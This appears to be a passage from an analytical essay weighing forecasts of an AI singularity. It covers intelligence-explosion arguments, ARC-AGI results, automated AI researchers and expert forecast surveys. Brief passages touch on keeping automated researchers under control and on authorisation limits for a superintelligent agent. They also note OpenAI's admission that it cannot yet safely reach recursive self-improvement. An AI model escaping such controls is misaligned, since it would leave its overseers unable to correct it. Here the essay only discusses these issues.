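He is probably right that discoveries get harder to make. But his chip example can also be used against him, because progress stayed exponential for over forty years even as each researcher contributed less and less. The number of researchers grew enough to sustain it, and AI could add researchers far faster than universities can train them. Shorter generations could help too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that even steadily shrinking gains can produce a mathematical singularity if each generation arrives sufficiently sooner than the last.

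Naam once put numbers on the problem, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Then an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is 70% of its own level, so the process would go backwards. The example is inconsistent, though. By the same rule the team could have built only its own equal, and yet it built something twice as intelligent. If we adjust the rule to fit that first success, then each designer of intelligence I builds a successor of intelligence

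I′ = 2√I

with the team's own intelligence set at 1. The successors then come out at 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and they level off at 4. Naam's conclusion survives, since there is no explosion, but his AI does get to improve itself for a while. Whether the difficulty really rises with the square is anyone's guess.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For AI research, that tenth might be the time it takes to train a model or build a chip factory. There are also physical limits, since the smallest transistors he describes are only about ten atoms across. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), technology stagnates if new bottlenecks outgrow innovations, but there could be a singularity if innovations outgrow bottlenecks. Nobody has a good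 way to count bottlenecks or innovations. AI research at ten times its present speed would still be a very big event, even if it fell well short of Good's explosion.

Thorstad's last reason is that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

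This is the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. In the Elo system, which rates chess and Go players, every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance rises exponentially, and wrote that none had. The claim that no such measure exists is now out of date, because METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, tracks the length of tasks models can handle and has risen exponentially. Whether a model that can handle tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent remains an open question.

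Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is more persuasive. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human, saying that a small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation, from a time when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence is not the same as the ability to design intelligent systems.

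Thorstad said on Into AI Safety that people who respond to his paper sometimes build counter-models, but more often retreat to a "weak" hypothesis that AI will improve until it reaches the human level. He regards this as a different claim. He argues that defenders of explosive growth have not made their case, though he does not say such growth is impossible. He seems to be right about the arguments published up to 2024.

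### Language models and the ARC puzzles

Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, *Alliancy*, September 2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He led AI research at Meta and left in 2025 to found a company that works on a different kind of AI, so he too has a commercial interest in the question.

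One of LeCun's reasons is that text contains too little of what people know. In his lectures, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 100 trillion bytes through the eyes. The largest language models are trained on about as much data, in text that would take a person many thousands of years to read. The child learns from seeing how objects move, fall and break, which people rarely write down. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of their actions, and then use those predictions to plan.

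His other well-known argument is mathematical. A language model writes one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n words is still correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

With one fatal error in every thousand words, an answer of 5,000 words would be correct less than 1% of the time.

The formula is right only if errors are independent and nobody can correct them. Models trained to reason often detect a mistake and go back, and they now complete software tasks that take experts many hours. This argument has failed, and so has one of LeCun's examples. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022 that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations.

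The ARC-AGI tests check his broader claim more fairly, because the AI researcher François Chollet designed them to defeat memorisation. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving certain shapes or recolouring them according to their number of holes. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2025, ordinary language models scored 0% and models trained to reason scored a few per cent, though at least two people had solved each puzzle. Within a year Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

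ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player must find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, and scores higher by using fewer actions. The best AI score on this version rose from about 0.5% to 30% between March and July.

In September the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both came from the same day but used different harnesses, the test software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can still refer to later. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The lower score is the one to compare with earlier models. The 37-point difference suggests that much of Astra's remaining trouble was in keeping track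 of what it had already seen, and that outside software could make up for it. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

These results count against the claim that systems built on language models cannot solve unfamiliar problems. A defender of LeCun could reply that the successful systems are no longer *just* language models, since developers have added memory software and a great deal of training by trial and error. That description is fair, but it makes the original claim much less interesting. The narrower claim, that such systems lack a child's grasp of the physical world, still stands. The ARC games are not much like the physical world, because they take place on small grids where every action has an exact result.

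### The missing ability to learn on the job

Nobody in this dispute seems to deny that today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience while working. Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares using AI to working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom it's "always their first day at the job".

A model can use the text in its context, and developers let it save notes in files to read later. The Astra results suggest that this helps, but reading notes is not the same as having acquired a skill. If developers instead keep changing the parameters as new experience comes in, the network tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem researchers have known since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting.

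The lack of continual learning limits AI most on long projects. A human researcher who has spent six months on a problem has a sense of what will not work, and much of that knowledge never gets written down. However, this limit does not rule out an intelligence explosion, since developers can train the next model on what the last one did. Retraining is slower and more expensive than learning on the job, and for now it needs people to run it.

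### Slow effects on society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that society would change slowly even if AI improved quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They expect AI's effects to be just as large, but spread over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that move at different speeds: inventing better methods, building products with them, people using those products, and organisations changing how they work to get the benefit. Factory owners at first used electric motors simply to replace the steam engine, and the large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors. Similarly, a 2024 US survey found that about 40% of adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption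 is even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. The rehiring that Marcus describes fits this account, since a company can lay people off much faster than it can learn to work without them.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how far experiments and permissions would hold back a superintelligent system. In his model, an agent makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. A share r of the available hypotheses is productive. With probability β, which stands for the agent's intelligence, it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

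π = β + (1 − β)r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a more intelligent agent (β = 0.9) succeeds 91% of the time and a less intelligent one (β = 0.1) succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is not quite five times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses get rarer, but never exceeds ninefold (0.9 / 0.1). In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose productive hypotheses took 902 units of time with slow physical tests, compared with 9.4 with quick digital ones. Requiring authorisation for some steps cut the more intelligent agent's advantage in the digital case from 8.6 times to 2.8.

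The limit of nine follows from the β values Luuk gives the two agents. His model also fixes how long each test takes, but a cleverer scientist might think of a quicker experiment, run many at once or learn more from each. Still, the model explains why intelligence alone wouldn't produce a new drug by next week.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion could begin inside a handful of AI companies, even if hospitals and factories were slow to adopt AI. Researchers at these companies are already keen users of AI and work mostly on software. Luuk accepts that the limits he describes are weaker in purely digital work. If the reply is right, AI could improve very quickly inside these companies while daily life looked fairly ordinary.

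## Who will do the remaining research: companies, universities or AI systems

People who agree about how far AI has come can still disagree about who will do the remaining research. Some expect companies to do it, because they think most of it is engineering on a scale nobody else can afford. Others think basic ideas are missing and will come from researchers, many of them at universities, who are free to try unfashionable things and publish what they find. OpenAI and others are trying to build AI systems that would take over much of the work from both groups.

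### Companies with large computers

The case for companies usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards). Sutton (2019) argued that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the computing available to them will stay the same, so they improve their programs by building in what people already know. That helps for a while, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method with far more of it does better. Sutton gives the example of the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of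 the game.

To conclude from this essay that companies will do the remaining research, we must also assume that today's methods are good enough to be worth scaling up and that only companies can pay to do it. There is good evidence for the second assumption. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* quotes a Stanford report saying that academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands. It also puts US federal funding for AI research and development at about $3.3 billion a year. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites public estimates that companies like OpenAI each spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

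However, Sutton's essay supports the case for companies less than people tend to assume. His explanation is that computing gets cheaper, which it does for everyone. If the price halves every two years, a group with a hundredth of a company's budget will be able to afford the company's present computer in about thirteen years. So the essay gives a reason to favor methods that improve with more computing, but it doesn't show that whoever has the most computing at any moment will make the discoveries.

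The novelist David Brin also based his prediction on spending. The Australian Computer Society reports that he told a conference that if AI ever became superintelligent, "it will come out of Wall Street". He said that finance spent more on AI research than the top two dozen universities combined, all of it in secret, and that this scared him. Brin said this some years ago, and today's leading systems have come from technology companies instead. He was right to expect rich and secretive organisations to lead. But if he was also right about the spending, that weakens his argument, because finance outspent the universities and still didn't build these systems.

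Patel makes a better argument for the companies, and it holds even if new ideas are needed. Researchers were gradually convinced by the transformer after Google published it, as people tested it with more and more compute. A small group might have fifty promising ideas and no way to tell which is the next transformer. On this view, companies decide which ideas succeed, wherever those ideas come from.

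This case would fail if larger training runs stopped producing much better models. It would also fail if groups with a handful of chips kept finding improvements that companies had missed and could show, without a company's help, that those improvements worked.

### What Sutton thinks of language models

Sutton himself disagrees that today's methods only need more scale. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that language models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

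The systems Sutton has in mind would act, predict what will happen, and correct themselves based on what does happen, for as long as they run. Each would have a goal, so that it could tell good actions from bad ones. To learn from a goal that is years away, it would keep estimating how likely it was to succeed. When a chess program takes a piece, for example, its estimate of winning rises, and that increase immediately rewards the move, before the game ends. Sutton says a language model has nothing like this. It predicts what a person would say, and in normal use it gets no feedback on whether its response was right.

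Patel objected that developers already train language models by trial and error on mathematics, where answers can be right or wrong, and asked why models could not add experience to what they have learned from text. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computing consequences, whereas the physical world has to be learned. He also said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it and then lost to people with more scalable methods, though he admitted he was speculating about why.

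Patel seems to have the stronger case so far. Systems that began as language models have since learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so starting from text is evidently not much of a handicap there. But their parameters don't change as they play, and Sutton's main complaint is that they don't learn during normal use.

People who cite "The Bitter Lesson" to show that scale will settle the remaining questions now claim more than Sutton, its author, does. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one period of 70 years and need not hold for the next 70. His alternative, a system that learns from experience, doesn't obviously favour universities either, because such a system can always use more compute to get more experience, whereas the supply of human text is finite.

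### Missing ideas and open research

The case for universities and open inquiry assumes that current AI methods lack something basic, that nobody knows where it will turn up, and that a small group could find it. If all three are true, it's better to have many people trying different things and sharing what they find than a few companies scaling up the same method.

Yann LeCun thinks researchers also need openness to know whether they have found anything. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, a summary of his views, quotes him as saying that "you cannot call it research unless you publish", because hype inside a company leads to delusion. This is too strong if he means that secret work can't succeed, since OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret and the model worked. But LeCun has a point about claims that customers can't test, such as a company's account of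 why its model works.

LeCun is both a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). AMI has raised $1.03 billion. According to VKTR, the company promises to publish its findings and release substantial parts of its code. OpenAI made similar promises when it began in 2015.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said the company had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and had set off such excitement about language models that nearly everyone dropped other lines of work. He recalled that in 2015 or 2016 perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI as in 2024, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

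Chollet thought people were neglecting program search, in which a computer tries many small programs until one turns every example input into the right output. This can work from two or three examples, whereas a neural network needs a great many. But the number of possible programs explodes as they get longer, so Chollet proposed using a neural network to choose which to try first, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick a few moves worth analysing.

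His figure of five to ten years is a guess, and he gave no method for it. Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without ChatGPT. Results on his own test give some support to both sides. At the time of the interview, Jack Cole had solved about 35% of the puzzles with a model of only 240 million parameters, by training it further on each new puzzle. Friends of Patel's said they had reached 25% on a different set of puzzles with a leading commercial model. Patel put the leading models at a thousand times the size of Cole's, so a good idea had made up for a very large difference in scale. Mike Knoop, who was funding a prize for the first open solution to reach 85%, expected that to take years. But six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on another set of the puzzles, using far more computing than the contest allowed. OpenAI had also needed a new idea, training a model to reason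 at length before answering, and it did not publish the details.

Ilya Sutskever is the most difficult case for supporters of open inquiry, because he agrees that ideas are missing but keeps his own secret. He was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling was a low-risk investment for companies because more data and computing reliably gave a better model. It also made everyone do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". Now he thinks it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but something important will still be missing.

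He thinks today's models lack the human ability to generalise. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and today's models are like the first student. People also learn mathematics and programming quickly, although evolution can hardly have prepared them for either. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, which machines could perhaps use too.

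Sutskever thinks that finding such ideas takes much less computing than building the best product. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he guesses would be about two of today's. If he is right, an academic with one to eight chips could run any of those experiments now. But he agreed with Patel that the transformer became famous only after larger tests. Few university departments can afford such tests. Safe Superintelligence can, because it has raised $3 billion and has no customers, while its rivals use much of their computing to run their products.

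When Patel asked how machines might learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". The missing idea might therefore come from a company that keeps its research private. He expects rivals would then see that something different was possible and try to work out how it was done. Knowledge spreads more slowly this way than through publication.

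The companies are also hiring the people who might have the ideas. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other institutions for what they call the "Silicon Tower". Professors who move take with them ideas they would have been free to publish at a university.

The belief that basic ideas are missing would be wrong if larger versions of today's systems learned new skills as readily as people do. If ideas are missing but closed companies find most of them, sceptics of scaling would be right, but people who hoped the ideas would come from open inquiry would still be disappointed.

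### Automated researchers

OpenAI wants AI systems to do the research. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that this is the company's main goal for the next few years, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 6 September, says that OpenAI now has, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

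For systems like this to make human researchers matter much less, they must learn to choose good problems as well as solve the ones people give them. They also need enough compute to run their experiments, and their developers must be able to let them work without losing control of them. OpenAI's post gives reasons to doubt each of these. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal part of the output of the company's agents. Compute already limits progress and may limit it more as other obstacles disappear. Fortune (2026) highlighted OpenAI's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). OpenAI says it would slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough.

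The target is also more modest than it sounds, because OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that works "under human supervision". Even if the company meets it in March 2028, people might still choose what to study.

Sutskever thinks AI companies have locked themselves into the idea of self-improving AI because they have too few other ideas. Sutton raised a different doubt when Patel suggested that millions of automated researchers, their number growing with the available compute, could one day improve AI systems by hand. Sutton pointed to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed an earlier champion at Go by learning purely from its own games rather than human ones, and asked why anyone would bring in another agent's expertise. This doesn't fully answer Patel, because researchers still had to think of AlphaZero's method and make it work. AI systems might do that kind of research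 too.

Companies would probably gain most from automated research at first, because an automated laboratory belongs to whoever owns the data centre, and renting one is expensive. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. If prices fall far enough, universities could gain a lot too. A professor with two students and no engineers can't build large, reliable software today. Cheap AI engineers would change that, but the professor would still lack the chips for a large training run.

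March 2028 will be a fair test of OpenAI's forecast. If people still have to steer most long research tasks then, the forecast will have been wrong, at least about the date. If AI systems work alone but only on problems that people have chosen and defined, human researchers will still matter a great deal, though perhaps fewer will be needed.

### How these views combine with "near" and "overhyped"

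Whether the singularity is near or overhyped is a separate question from who will do the remaining research. Many people who expect a near singularity also expect companies and automated researchers to do that work, and many who think it is overhyped expect universities to do it. These combinations seem natural, but people can consistently hold others.

If the singularity requires only more scale, its date depends mainly on how fast companies can build computers, which suggests years rather than decades. But even if companies do the work, there may be no singularity, because AI might improve at a steady, expensive pace, like the computer chips in Thorstad's example.

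LeCun and Sutskever both think AI still needs new ideas, but LeCun is sceptical about the present boom, while Sutskever gives a fairly early date. Sutskever told Patel it would take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2045. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is also 2045. A missing idea makes the date hard to predict but not necessarily distant, because someone could find the idea next month. Companies now have the computers to try it at full size, which they lacked during the neural network research of the 1990s, so progress could then be more sudden than if scaling had been enough.

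The use of automated researchers is consistent with both views too. They could set off the intelligence explosion Good described. They could also do nearly all AI research but get less from each improvement than from the last, as in Naam's example, or finish a week's programming in an hour and then wait a month for a training run.

### A percentage for universities

None of the people and organisations discussed here estimates how much of the remaining research will come from universities. The Atlantic Council argues that universities are important, but its evidence is mainly historical, namely that deep learning and reinforcement learning came out of federally funded academic laboratories. Chollet's figure of five to ten years is about closed research and hype, not universities in particular.

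The percentage of research done by companies, universities or AI systems depends on whether one counts money, ideas or hours. Suppose a university group finds a new learning method with eight chips, and a company then spends $5 billion turning it into a product. The university did almost none of the research if measured by spending, but it may have contributed the most important idea. Measured by hours, AI systems already do most of the research at OpenAI, where agents run for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, although people still decide what to research.

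## What technologists and academics forecast, and how earlier forecasts did

Surveys and forecasts put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to the end of the century. Some of that range reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from asking people different questions.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. For its fourth survey, it invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 answers, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It published the results in September 2026, but the answers predate GPT-5. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of AI experts as well as superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, FRI asks for specific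 numbers and later checks them. FRI's medians below come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The project's latest forecast is in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews conducted in October 2026.

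| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Authors of AI papers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| AI experts (FRI) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
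| Superforecasters (FRI) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | Three to five years away |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027 |

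Company leaders who give dates tend to give earlier ones. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of 2025, or within two years. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes Altman as seeing AGI "coming into view". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The last two statements are hard to prove wrong because they contain no date.

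### How the question changes the date

The two AI Impacts medians come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. This makes little sense, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had the same problem, with medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts says the two questions have always got very different answers, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest survey are unsure why. One likely cause is that the occupation question comes after questions about particular jobs, including one the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who have just pictured a surgeon or a priest will probably give a later date than those asked about tasks in general.

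A strict definition of AGI pushes the date later. FRI's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation AI masters. Suppose there were 20 such occupations and AI had a 90% chance of mastering each one by 2040. If the chances were independent, the probability that it would master all 20 by then would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. The real chances are not independent, since one advance can help in many occupations, but requiring mastery of every occupation still lowers the probability a lot.

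The condition "before 2100" works in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the futures in which AGI comes later or never. FRI's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2100. A forecaster with that view and a conditional median of 2050 gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%). The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2062 if the forecaster spreads the remaining probability evenly over 2050 to 2100. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is only 60%, the same calculation gives about 2083.

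Forecast dates on Metaculus vary with what the system must do. A "weakly general" system has to pass a text conversation test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The harder question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, which needs good robotics, and its median forecast is four years later.

Few surveys cover the singularity itself. In Emerj's older survey, *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, 32 researchers, nearly all in AI, described how they expected it to happen. Only 8% described an intelligence explosion, while 19% expected people to merge with machines. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that researchers who expect a singularity may not expect the intelligence explosion Good described.

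### Whether affiliation predicts the answer

FRI has the best direct evidence on whether technologists and academics forecast differently. When it launched its panel in 2025, it reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also reported that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier laboratories did. So forecasts seem to differ more between a few executives and nearly everyone else than between companies and universities.

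AI Impacts' surveys can't settle the matter because they probably under-represent staff at frontier laboratories, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Its 2016 survey did find a large difference by region. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected this within 74 years.

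Academics and company scientists can also agree. In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint paper on automated AI research. They included the professors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's Jack Clark and a vice-president at Meta. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* that they thought that within two years AI could automate most AI research projects that now take months. LeCun, who has his own company, is still among the best-known sceptics.

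People who say that academics reject the companies' view often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The survey accompanied a report by 24 researchers and had 475 respondents, 67% from academia, according to The Decoder. TechSpot reports in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* that 76% said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

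This forecast is about how AGI might be reached, not when. In another 2025 survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Many researchers evidently doubt that current methods will produce AGI but still expect it to be achieved. It's also unclear whether the respondents would count today's heavier use of training by trial and error among "current approaches".

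In the Cybernews survey, about 52% of respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough. Yet 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. At least 18% must therefore think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or will come within five years. Sutskever, who expects it in five to 20 years, is less unusual than he might seem.

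We should not put much weight on the exact percentages, because each could easily be wrong by ten points even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random. The respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that no journal had reviewed, and 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. Sandle (2026) probably reported the same survey in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Sandle says that more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, which fits the Cybernews figures of 39.2% for slowing it and 15.7% for a temporary halt.

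### Unreleased systems and financial interests

Two common explanations for company leaders' earlier dates are that they see systems outsiders do not and that they profit when other people believe in rapid progress.

The first explanation gained some support in November 2026. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues say this report was the biggest single reason they all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year. He based this partly on METR's estimate and partly on AI's recent results in mathematics, according to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」*.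 So some outsiders moved towards the insiders' dates after METR examined inside data. But METR could not publish all of the data, so others cannot fully check its estimate.

Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Hinton's reaction to hearing from Christiano that AI might surpass people in 18 months. Hinton had been scaring people by saying it might happen within ten years. Christiano has ties to OpenAI, but Hinton is an emeritus professor who left Google in 2023, and it is hard to see what he would gain from expressing alarm.

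Inside knowledge probably can't explain most of the gap, though. Companies usually release their models within months of training them, so insiders see perhaps a year further ahead than the public. That could move a forecast from 2029 to 2028, but not from 2050 to 2028. People whose forecasts differ by decades must disagree about what remains to be done, and seeing the next model early would settle that only if the model were very surprising.

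Sceptics prefer to explain the companies' claims by financial interest. Barfield reports that many researchers see the claims as marketing spin. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor quoted by Live Science, says that Musk and people at OpenAI and Anthropic are "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". *Doomsday tech*, an article by the news agency AFP published in Prothom Alo, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to sell shares to the public soon, and that even frightening warnings can make AI look powerful and worth investing in.

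Executives with shares to sell have a reason to exaggerate, but people without that reason also give early dates. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He said his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The earliest median in the table comes from a non-profit that wants a pause.

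Self-selection may matter more than either explanation, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Some evidence for this predates the current boom. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. AI Impacts later sorted these predictions by group and found that people working towards AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, even though the AGI group had no powerful secret models and few of them had valuable shares.

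### Predictions that came too early

Two forecasts made in 1965 were wrong. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and a university professor, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Vinge opened his 1993 essay with the claim that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. Almost nothing could have refuted the claim if it can be defended by saying that the means existed by then but people hadn't used them properly. His wider range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended.

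Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 can't be checked yet either, but he agreed to a test of the first. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by the end of 2029. The loser pays $20,000 to a charity. Judges question the computer and three people for two hours each, and the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Today's models seem likely to manage this, if they can't already. Kurzweil would then win the bet, but the result wouldn't show that the machine could do everything a person can.

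Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be correct. In 2020 Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, and they called more than half plainly false and about a quarter true or mostly true. Much of what Kurzweil expected had not arrived by 2019, so we might reasonably add some years to his dates. But his date for human-level AI no longer looks eccentric, as it did in 1999.

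Armstrong and Sotala found that over a third of the predictions in their collection put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. They also concluded that experts predicted no differently from other people, a finding that critics of AI forecasting often repeat. AI Impacts later traced this conclusion to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was an error. The 15-to-25-year pattern still holds, and it should make us suspicious of any forecast in that range, including AI Impacts' own median of 18 years after the survey.

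### Predictions that came too late

In recent years, experts have mostly erred the other way. The median AI Impacts forecast for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Forecasters who had used all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise their dates later as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest they were too slow to learn from it. Bengio has admitted this, saying that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries".

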